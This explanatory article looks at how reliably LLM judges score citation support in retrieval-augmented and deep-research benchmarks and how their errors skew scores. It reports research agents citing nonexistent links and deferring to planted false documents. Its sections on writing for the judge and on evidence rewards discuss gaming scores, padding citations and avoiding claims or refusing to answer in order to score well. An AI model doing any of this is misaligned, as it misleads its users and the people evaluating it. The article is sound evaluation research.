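The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the pairs, but they would have agreed on 34% by assigning labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, is (0.56 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

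On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. The label may have drawn their attention to something in the passage, or they may have deferred to it. The topics were also different, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were more accurate.

To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. Where the assessors had worked alone, this person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs, with the assessors on 31%, and with neither on the rest. If this person was always right, the sample represents all the disputes, and every label the assessors and GPT-4o agreed on was correct, then GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%. Those are generous assumptions, and a different person might have sided with the assessors.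 But the result is a good reason not to treat a single assessor's label as the truth.

The assessors' mistakes mostly came from careless reading. For example, one assessor marked the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated as unsupported, although the cited passage gives both ages. Assessors also sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't back it up, perhaps because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists, overlooking the ends of sentences, and marking sentences as partially supported when the passage only shared their theme.

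GPT-4o and the assessors still ranked the systems similarly. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. Errors on individual citations partly cancel out when a system's score is an average over hundreds of citations.

### Judges that favour some systems

The errors cancel out less well if a judge is more lenient with some systems than with others. The track's next round used another judge model, GPT-OSS 120B, alongside the human assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave every system a higher citation recall than the assessors did, when partial support counts as half. One system scored 0.78 from the assessors and 0.82 from the model, but another scored 0.48 from the assessors and 0.79 from the model, which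 moved it from 17th place to sixth.

Upadhyay and colleagues call GPT-OSS 120B a reliable surrogate for human assessors when comparing systems, and its ranking is similar overall to theirs. But that similarity doesn't help much in choosing between two particular systems, because a difference of 0.3 between their scores could come entirely from the judge.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a related competition that asked for reports based on news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. A sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited fully supported it on its own. An automatic scorer built on Llama 3 70B was again more lenient than the human assessors. It gave one system 0.97 for support, while they gave it 0.48.

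A second judge model in the same competition, GPT-5 Mini, was strict. An error in assigning work had left 7,961 of about 25,000 citations without a human label, so Lawrie and colleagues used the model to label them. They also ran it on a balanced sample of 1,000 citations that people had already judged, where its precision and recall were both about 0.81. If half of those citations had support, the model rejected 19% of the supported ones and accepted 18% of the unsupported ones. The human assessors may have made some of these apparent errors, because the organisers found a similar level of agreement when they checked a small sample of the human labels themselves.

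### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose a share *s* of a system's claims have support, and the judge passes a share *p* of the supported claims and *q* of the unsupported ones. Then

reported support = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

If 90% of the claims have support and the judge passes 90% of those and 30% of the others, it reports that 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% are supported. This is only six points too low because the two kinds of error partly offset each other. The judge's individual verdicts are much worse than that small error suggests. Out of 100 claims, it flags 16 as unsupported, but nine of those are supported.

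The same judge reports 60% for a system with only 50% support, so the true gap of 40 points between the two systems is reported as 24. In general, such a judge multiplies every difference by *p* − *q*, here 0.6. This doesn't change the ranking as long as *p* and *q* are the same for every system, but they clearly weren't in the TREC results.

As in step grading, a judge's errors accumulate when a benchmark requires every link in an evidence chain to pass. If each sound link has a 95% chance of passing and the errors are independent, a sound five-link chain passes only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. For example, a judge that rejects every calculated figure will reject both the 3% and the 4% in the mine question. If all the errors fell on the same chains, 95% of sound chains would pass, and if no chain had more than one error, 75% would.

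The formula also works backwards. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can recover the true share:

*s* = (reported support − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)

In the example, this gives (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.9. A biased judge can therefore still give a usable average if someone has measured its errors on similar claims and published them.

### Eight judges and a Taylor series

In 2024, judging whether a source supports a claim was hard even for models trained to do it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of only about 80% on AttributionBench, a test from that year. Macro-F1 averages how well a model identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones.

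Recent models do better on some material. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims, and with another on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled, which is about how often the judges agreed with them. The second annotator found 46 unsupported claims, of which Gemini 3 Flash missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one. However, both samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected. In ordinary use a judge accepts most claims, so it has many more chances to accept an unsupported one.

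In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the sourced claims in a long report to make the task difficult. The report covered 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes, and the alterations included wrong dates, reversed causes and citations to the wrong page. Eight judges then assessed 624 claim-citation pairs, deciding first whether the source was relevant and then whether it supported the claim.

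One altered claim describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" that approximates a function near a point. It cites a calculus textbook that defines the series as an infinite sum. The source is relevant but contradicts the claim, so the citation should pass the first test and fail the second. A judge that only checks whether the page covers the Taylor series would accept the citation.

The judges caught most altered claims, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all the outright negations. Their more common mistake was rejecting supported claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%.

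GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores for support, 0.671 and 0.649, but they would score the same report very differently. According to the reference labels, 18.4% of the pairs were supported. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini passed about 26% of the pairs and GPT-OSS-120B about 12%. On an ordinary report where 90% of pairs are supported, the same error rates would produce scores of 75% and 48%.

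Leung and colleagues could not distinguish any of the eight judges by their F1 scores on factual support, because all the confidence intervals overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, but its higher F1 score (0.750 versus 0.649) could be due to chance.

### Reference labels from a panel of models

Six models produced the initial reference labels for that comparison. A human reviewer then checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed, 115 of which were about factual support.

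The labels for the altered claims can be justified without the panel, because the researchers changed "infinite" to "finite" themselves and know that the textbook contradicts the claim. The test is therefore good evidence that judges can catch planted errors.

The labels for the unaltered claims are less certain. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, but only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported, so many unaltered claims must have been rejected too. Those citations may be bad, since a model can attach a poor source to a true statement. The panel may also have been too strict. The reviewer could have corrected this, but confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions after seeing the models' verdicts, which may have influenced the review. The TREC assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its labels. If all six models misread a source in the same way and the reviewer doesn't correct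 them, a judge that reads it correctly is scored as wrong.

Two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also on the panel. GPT-5-mini ranked first for relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first for factual support. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't explain their findings on cost, which seems right, because cheap judges from outside the panel also did well. The overlap is still a reason to doubt the two first-place rankings.

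The comparison measures how closely each judge agrees with a human-checked panel of similar models. Validating a judge's accuracy on ordinary citations would require labels from people who read the sources before seeing any model's verdict.

### Disagreement over what to flag

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five judges against human labels from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had compared with passages from papers. The table gives the results for 208 of these claims.

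| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

They then ran the judges on cited answers that four open models had written to research questions, using several methods. The judges marked about 3% to 18% of citations as unsupported, depending on the judge and the method. For the same answers, the strictest judge reported three to six times as many unsupported citations as the most lenient.

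Goo and colleagues attribute much of this difference to strict judges rejecting good citations, as they did on SciFact. That is probably part of the explanation, but the SciFact error rates can't hold for the new answers. DeBERTa-NLI rejected three-quarters of the supported claims on SciFact. If it had done the same here, it would have flagged at least three-quarters of the citations, however many were bad, but it flagged 18% of a sample of 300. A judge's error rate can therefore differ greatly between sets of claims, which limits how far anyone can use published rates to correct a score.

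Judges that flag similar numbers of citations can flag different ones. The published agreement figures imply that AttrScore-3B flagged 13 of the 300 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only five were the same. They agreed on 92% of the sample, mainly because both accepted almost every citation. A researcher looking for bad citations would get a mostly different list from each judge.

### A limit on the errors that get through

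If no judge is reliable, a developer can at least try to limit how many bad citations it misses. Goo and colleagues do this with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. It needs a judge that gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim, and a set of citations that people have labelled as unsupported:

1. Run the judge on the *n* unsupported citations and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
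2. Choose the share of bad citations to catch, such as 90%.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by that share, round up to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*th score as the threshold.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold, so that a person can review it.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th score. This holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge gives supported and unsupported citations similar scores, so the threshold also flags many supported citations and people have more to review.

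The argument requires new bad citations to resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set the threshold with easy cases, pairing answers with the wrong passages from the same paper, and it caught 90% of similar cases, as promised. When they applied it to 71 unsupported SciFact claims, in which the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim, it caught only 37%. They could restore the 90% by setting the threshold with these harder cases, but people would have to review about 46% of all citations instead of 3% to 6%.

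That is a serious drawback, but Goo and colleagues point out that SciFact's cases are close to the hardest a system would meet. A mine inspectorate would do best to set the threshold using a few hundred labeled citations from its own system. Goo and colleagues suggest at least 200. The method limits only the share of bad citations that get past the reviewers, and doesn't measure how many there were to begin with.

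### Judges that see only part of the source

Even a perfect judge will reject good citations if a program shows it only part of each source and leaves out the supporting text.

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared a system that searches for passages to answer each question with one that answers from a wiki prepared by a model. Human annotators checked 50 claims from each system. The automatic scorer had received shortened passages for 49 of the search system's claims and none of the wiki system's. It agreed with the annotators on only 17 of the search system's claims. For questions that required several documents, the search system's support rate rose from 32% to 76% after the researchers corrected the scorer.

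Besides the shortening, another cause was that the scorer labelled 40 of the 100 claims as partly supported, while one annotator used that label ten times and the other three. But the shortening affected only one of the two systems, so it would have made the comparison unfair even with a perfect scorer. Goo and colleagues also warn that checking only the beginning of each passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. To avoid this, they divided each passage into overlapping windows and accepted the citation if any window supported the claim.

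### Reports with working links

Research agents cite live web pages, so graders first have to check whether each link works, which is the easiest part to automate. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 5% to 18% of the links cited by ten systems didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of all the links had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, and had probably never existed. In a separate test, three models could use a small program to check their links and correct them, and broken links fell below 1%.

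A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted each claim and its citations from the models' reports, and judge models checked whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

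They also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose, while links and relevance stayed above 92%:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues conclude that models handle too much information badly. How well the figures support this depends on the judge, which was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page when it assessed relevance. The paper gives no limit for the factual check, so it's unclear whether the judge was given whole pages. The researchers calibrated the factual check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how many were wrong. Even with that number, a sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. If 45 out of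 50 verdicts were right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

The published scores put some limits on the judge's errors. If the judge passes supported claims more often than unsupported ones, the score it gives a model can't exceed *p*, the share of supported claims that it passes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, so *p* must be at least that high. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, so at most 0.477/0.768, or 62%, of its claims were truly supported, and fewer if the judge also passed some unsupported claims. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 Mini's true figure is at most 51%. So a large share of these two models' citations probably did fail, unless the judge was much stricter with some models than with others.

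How the program pairs claims with citations could produce that kind of difference. The program attaches a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it as well, although the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence. It also checks each citation separately, so a sentence that compares the two mines fails even if it cites both annual reports. A model that combines more sources will lose more marks this way.

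More searching gives a model more sources to combine, so checking each one separately could explain part of the fall in the table. It's unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's drop from 79% to 17%, but it might explain much of Claude Opus 4.6's smaller drop. The paper doesn't say how many citations each percentage is based on, and some of the samples may be small. People could test the explanation by taking a sample of claims from the shallow and deep searches and labelling them after reading all the sources for each sentence together.

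### Which agent made the mistake

A developer can't tell what to fix from a single score for a report, because many research systems divide the work among several agents. One agent might summarise Mine B's report, a second might write notes from the summary, and a third, the orchestrator, might assemble the final text. Any of them could get the staffing figure wrong or drop its citation.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, check each agent against the material it received. This assumes that its inputs are correct, so an agent isn't blamed for repeating someone else's mistake. A judge model looks for four faults in order:

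1. The inputs don't fully support the sentence.
2. The inputs support it, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
3. The inputs had citations, but the agent left them all out.
4. The agent kept some citations, but they don't cover the whole sentence.

If the note-writing agent had changed 250 workers to 300 and the orchestrator had copied that figure, the orchestrator would pass the first check and the note-writing agent would fail it.

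For AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences and the researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of theirs. This is possible because much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. A developer therefore can't tell which agent to fix first from the agents' individual error rates alone. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

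Hirsch and colleagues compared the judge with people on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators labelled each sentence, and a third decided where they disagreed. The judge matched the final human labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.71 with each other before the third settled their disagreements, so the judge agreed with people somewhat less than a second person would.

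The 84.7% figure is rough because about one label in four is wrong, and it may also be too high. The search for an error starts with the orchestrator and moves to earlier agents only if the orchestrator passes, so any false alarm at the first check adds to the orchestrator's total. Tracing an error further back takes several correct decisions. In the human check, the judge found the right input passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. If that rate held at every stage and the errors were independent, tracing through two stages would succeed about 56% of the time.

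A diagnosis that is too unreliable for a public ranking can still be useful to a developer, and these results were good enough to suggest repairs. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of the researcher agents' notes. Citation recall rose by five percentage points and precision by three to seven, with no loss in report quality.

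### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

Better labels could resolve much of the uncertainty about these scores. In specialised subjects, experts should label the claims, and they should read the source before they see any model's verdict. At least two people should label each claim, with a third to settle disagreements, since the TREC results show how much a single reader can miss. The labellers and the judge model should have the full text of all the sources for a sentence together.

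Benchmark reports should then include the judge's *p* and *q* for each system compared. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because two judges with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. Rates from another benchmark aren't enough either, as DeBERTa-NLI's results show.

This doesn't require experts to label everything. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of a system's claims and flags 16%, as in the earlier example. Experts check 100 randomly chosen claims from each group and find that 4 of the accepted claims and 44 of the flagged ones lack support. The estimated share of unsupported claims is

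0.84 × 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.44 = 10.4%

which is close to the true 10%. Two hundred expert labels per system would therefore correct most of the judge's bias. The estimate for the accepted claims would still be rough, because it rests on four cases, so any extra labels should go to that group.

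## Does a high evidence score mean a reliable answer?

Suppose experts have corrected every judging error and found that sources support 95% of a system's claims. When the system gives Mine B's injury rate, an inspector can be fairly sure the cited report supports it. But the report itself may be wrong, and even an accurate support score doesn't measure that.

If sources support a share *s* of a system's claims, and a share *t* of those supported claims are true, then

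share of claims that are both supported and true = *s* × *t*

A system with 95% support but poor sources, where *t* is 80%, gets 76%, while one with 85% support but better sources, where *t* is 98%, gets 83%.

### Supported but false

TREC's assessors knowingly accepted false answers of this kind. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, an answer counted as correct if the document supported it, even if the document was wrong. That was reasonable for a competition that tested whether systems could find answers in a fixed collection of news articles. One assessor judged all the responses to a question, on average about 309 pairs of answers and documents, and only had to read them. Checking whether the articles were accurate would have taken outside research, and systems would have lost marks for journalists' mistakes.

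The same rule is riskier when a research agent searches the open web and someone acts on the answer. *DRNoise* (2026) tests what agents do when one document in their collection is false. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document contains the answer, but the agent can combine certificate and delivery records to identify Brindle Components. A separate set of records leads to the same supplier. The researchers then add a trade-magazine review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication, and run the agent again.

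Four of the five models tested solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the false document and 1% to 26% with it. The fifth solved only 13% even without it. The benchmark scores only answers. If it also scored citations, an agent that answered "Orison Fabrication" and cited the review would get full marks for citation recall and precision.

The researchers tried several changes with GPT-5.4. In the table, deference is the share of tasks that the model had solved without the false document but now answered with the false claim.

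| Condition, with the false document present | Right answers out of 100 | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-magazine review makes the false claim | 12 | 84.0% |
| Official audit report makes the false claim | 12 | 82.7% |
| Anonymous forum post makes the false claim | 35 | 54.3% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instructions to check summaries against records | 64–67 | 19.8–21.0% |
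| Direct true report replaces one set of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| Model receives all the records without searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The direct true report raised the number of tasks answered correctly from 12 to 63. An agent that picked one of two conflicting reports at random would get about 50 right, so the increase doesn't show that the agent checked its sources more carefully. The last row is better evidence that GPT-5.4 can weigh records against a false summary when it has all the records. In the original test, it retrieved at least one truthful record every time, but the false review cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5.

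The more specific instructions also worked well, although they warned the agent about the trap in the test. Every task contains a planted falsehood and scattered true records, so the results don't show how often ordinary research goes wrong in this way.

One remedy is to score the sources as well. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates cited web pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three cover the content's relevance to the question, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, the owner's accountability, the author's accountability, the website's reputation and the clarity of the layout. The benchmark doesn't score the answers, so a system could do well by citing excellent pages that it had misread.

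A judge model assigns the ratings. Jin and colleagues compared its ratings of 45 pages with the average ratings of two graduate students. The typical difference was 0.37 points for factual accuracy, 0.56 for relevance and 0.91 for freshness, although they describe all the differences as within 0.5. They used these 45 pages to choose examples for the judge's prompts, so the judge may do worse on new pages. Agreement with the students shows that the judge applies the rating scheme much as they do, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a false page.

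Source ratings would help a reader avoid anonymous forum posts. They would help less with Mine A's annual report, which contains a misprint despite having an accountable owner. GPT-5.4 followed the false audit report about as often as the false review, though the audit report would score higher on reputation. To catch errors in reputable sources, a system has to compare them with other evidence.

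### Contrary evidence left out

Suppose a system writes "Injuries at Mine B fell after a new training course at the start of July" and cites the company newsletter, which reports three injuries in June and one in July. The newsletter supports the claim. But the mine's monthly reports to the regulator show five injuries in the first half of the year and five in the second.

A judge given only the claim and the newsletter gets the same input whether or not the regulator's figures exist. Its verdict must be the same either way, so a better judge wouldn't solve the problem.

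Citing the contrary evidence can even lower the score. Under ALCE's rules, if the system cites the regulator's figures beside the newsletter, the judge may find that the two sources together no longer entail the claim, and recall falls from 1 to 0. If the judge still finds the claim supported, the regulator's figures count as an irrelevant citation and precision falls from 1 to 0.5. The system could keep full marks by describing the half-yearly figures in a separate sentence, but this would not raise its score.

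A grader therefore needs to see more than the cited sources, starting with the agent's search history. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 tasks, despite having retrieved truthful evidence on all of them. But an agent that searched only for praise of the training course might never find the regulator's figures, so the grader also needs an independent collection of sources.

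### Writing for the judge

Developers can also raise an evidence score by adapting their system to the judge. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, did this in a competition to write fact-checking articles from supplied web pages. The score was the average of four measures: agreement with a human-written article, citation precision, citation recall and the share of the supplied pages that the article cited. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which checked whether each cited page supported its sentence. Galat and Rizoiu cited one page per sentence, which made precision and recall equal, so the judge's verdicts determined half of their score.

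Their program filled in a template by copying a sentence from each page and putting "According to" and the website's name in front of it. Before copying a sentence, it ran the competition's own judge on it, with the same prompt, and tried the next sentence on the page if the judge rejected it. The entry came second out of 11, scoring 0.484 against the winner's 0.546.

Some of this fitting improved the writing. Naming the website tells readers where a statement comes from, and it raised the overall score by 0.020 in validation. Adding a reviewer's name to the citing sentence lowered citation precision and recall by 0.037 and the overall score by 0.020. Galat and Rizoiu think the penalty was correct, because the cited page doesn't show who reviewed the claim. An editor might also object and move the name to a separate sentence.

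Replacing a rejected sentence mainly produced one that the judge would accept. Both sentences came from the cited page, so the page supported both, and the replacement could be less relevant to the article. When the program chose sentences by their relevance to the claim under review, the judge accepted fewer of them. Even after this fitting to the judge, precision and recall were both only 0.299 in the official results. Formatting problems may explain some of the failures, but a perfect judge would have accepted nearly every sentence copied from the page it cited.

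A useful test is whether a change would help a reader who never sees the score. Naming the source and removing an unsupported detail would both help that reader. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their gains are in scoring rather than writing quality, and that their template doesn't produce the fluent articles that journalism needs.

Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winning team dropped citations the judge would have rejected, but they didn't test this. That team cited only 56% of the supplied pages but scored 0.671 for citation precision and recall. Dropping a bad citation helps readers if the team also drops the unsupported claim, but it can also remove evidence that readers needed to see.

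### Evidence scores as training rewards

Galat and Rizoiu adjusted their system by hand. When an evidence score is used as a training reward, a model has far more chances to find flaws in the score. In *Dr.Credit*, for example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts at each question, or 51,200 attempts in all.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to search medical texts and answer exam-style questions. It rewarded the models for right answers and, separately, for good use of evidence. A judge model applied 15 yes-or-no criteria in five groups: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring relevant evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

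The judge grades each step only on the criteria that fit it. For example, it grades a search on whether the model looks for relevant evidence, and the next step on how the model appraises and applies what it found. Training compares each step's score with those of other steps in similar situations, then multiplies the result by 0.05 and adds it to the signal from the final answer. A good search can therefore receive some credit even if the model later misreads the results.

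Compared with training on final answers alone, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for the smaller model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues kept three benchmarks out of training, and accuracy on those rose in five of six comparisons. When they gave the evidence reward to each attempt as a whole instead of to its steps, average accuracy rose by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, so most of the gain depended on rewarding the right step.

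An answer key determined accuracy, so the models couldn't have achieved this gain just by earning higher scores from the judge. The result is good evidence that rewarding the use of evidence can improve answers. But it doesn't show that the sources support more of the models' individual claims, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models may learn to meet the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

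Zhu and colleagues' agent writes long reports, which have no single right answer. Each question instead comes with a list of requirements for the report. A judge model reads every page the agent opens and gives it credit for each requirement:

- 0.5 for valuable new evidence
- 0.2 for partial new support
- 0 for nothing beyond what the agent has already found

The first page to give both of Mine A's figures might get 0.5, and a second page with the same figures would get nothing. The search that led to a page also gets that page's credit, plus 0.1 for each requirement supported by the short extracts from results the agent didn't open. No page visit or search can get more than 1. Training combines this credit with a reward for the finished report. That reward depends 70% on how well the report meets the requirements and 15% on its citations.

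With the credit for pages and searches, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 58.2 to 61.7. Three of the benchmarks came from outside the training data, and judge models that Zhu and colleagues hadn't used in training scored them. The agent gained between 2.9 and 4.4 points on each, so the gains probably didn't come only from learning one judge's preferences. But these benchmarks mainly grade what a report covers and how well it covers it, so a report can score well even if some of its claims are false.

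The citation reward also has a possible flaw. It combines whether a claim's cited sources support it as a group and what share of them support it individually, which discourages agents from padding their citations. But if a source must fully support the claim on its own to count, an agent that cites Mine B's injury and staffing tables for the 4% rate gets no credit for support, while one that cites a newspaper stating "4%" gets full credit. Such a rule could teach agents to prefer direct statements to records, the habit that misled them in *DRNoise*. The effect may be small, since this measure makes up only 9% of the report's reward and the agent also earns credit for finding records.

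The clearest reported side effect of rewarding evidence is excess citation, which Liu, Zhang and Xiao saw in the model they trained. In Zhu and colleagues' study, reports grew during training to between about 4,600 and 4,900 tokens. The credit for pages and searches probably wasn't the main cause, because reports also grew without it and both versions received a small reward for length.

A reward for the share of supported claims could also encourage safe, trivial statements. If sources support 16 of a report's 20 claims, deleting the other four raises its score from 80% to 100%. That helps the reader if the four were guesses, but not if they were the report's most useful conclusions. Refusing to answer also avoids unsupported claims. Neither habit would earn much reward in *FaithMed* or *Dr.Credit*, where rewards depend mostly on right answers or complete reports.

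### Whether citations help readers catch errors

Defenders of evidence scoring can reply that a wrong answer is at least easier to catch when it cites its source. An inspector who opens Mine A's report might notice that the table gives 21 injuries and the text gives 12. Without a citation, the inspector wouldn't know where to look.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 90 people. Participants rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the code behind them, and a third saw citations to the steps of the analysis.

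| Average rating | Statements only | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The interface that showed the citations also marked the errors in red, so the citations' large apparent effect is partly due to people believing a warning. The code had no such marks, and it still lowered the average rating of wrong statements from 1.63 to 0.03. This is better evidence that people can find errors themselves when they can see the working, although on average they ended up undecided rather than convinced the statements were wrong.

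People also have to look at the evidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, some with icons for its sources. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, and the source icons made no clear difference. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested the appearance of evidence rather than its content. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, only 14 said they always verified answers.

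Showing readers the relevant passage makes an answer faster to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using the full document, retrieved passages or a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. The explanations also made them faster, but participants relied on the explanations too much and made more mistakes. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers open cited evidence in small steps. In its lab study, people who used it wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims than people who used a chat tool for papers, with similar effort.

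These studies support the defenders' reply when the evidence is easy to see and conflicts with the answer. They support it less when the source itself is wrong. Someone who opens the trade-magazine review will find that it names Orison Fabrication, as the agent reported, and may become more confident in the wrong answer. A citation still helps if the error is discovered later, because an inspectorate can find and correct every answer that relied on the faulty source.

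### An experiment on reliability

Researchers could test directly whether raising an evidence score makes answers more reliable. They would train one version of a system with the evidence score in its reward and another without it, then give both the same new questions.

A judge model that the developers hadn't used should score the citations, and people should label a sample of them. If support scores rise with the training judge but not with the new one, the system has learned to score well with that particular judge. Zhu and colleagues partly do this by using other judges, but the new judge should score support as well as the overall report.

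The graders should also have a collection of sources that the developers haven't seen, including known contrary evidence and a few false documents. They could then measure how often each version mentions the main evidence against its conclusion, and how often a false document changes its answer. The second measure could follow *DRNoise*, but the graders would need new tasks once developers had trained on the published ones.

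Finally, experts should check whether supported and unsupported claims are true, using evidence beyond the cited sources. Suppose they check 200 of each kind from each version. If 190 of the supported claims and 140 of the unsupported ones are true, support helps a reader decide what to believe. If the numbers are 180 and 176, it barely helps.

The experts should also compare the two versions. If the evidence reward raises the share of supported claims from 70% to 90%, but 85% of all claims are true in each version, the training has improved the system's citations without making its claims more accurate.
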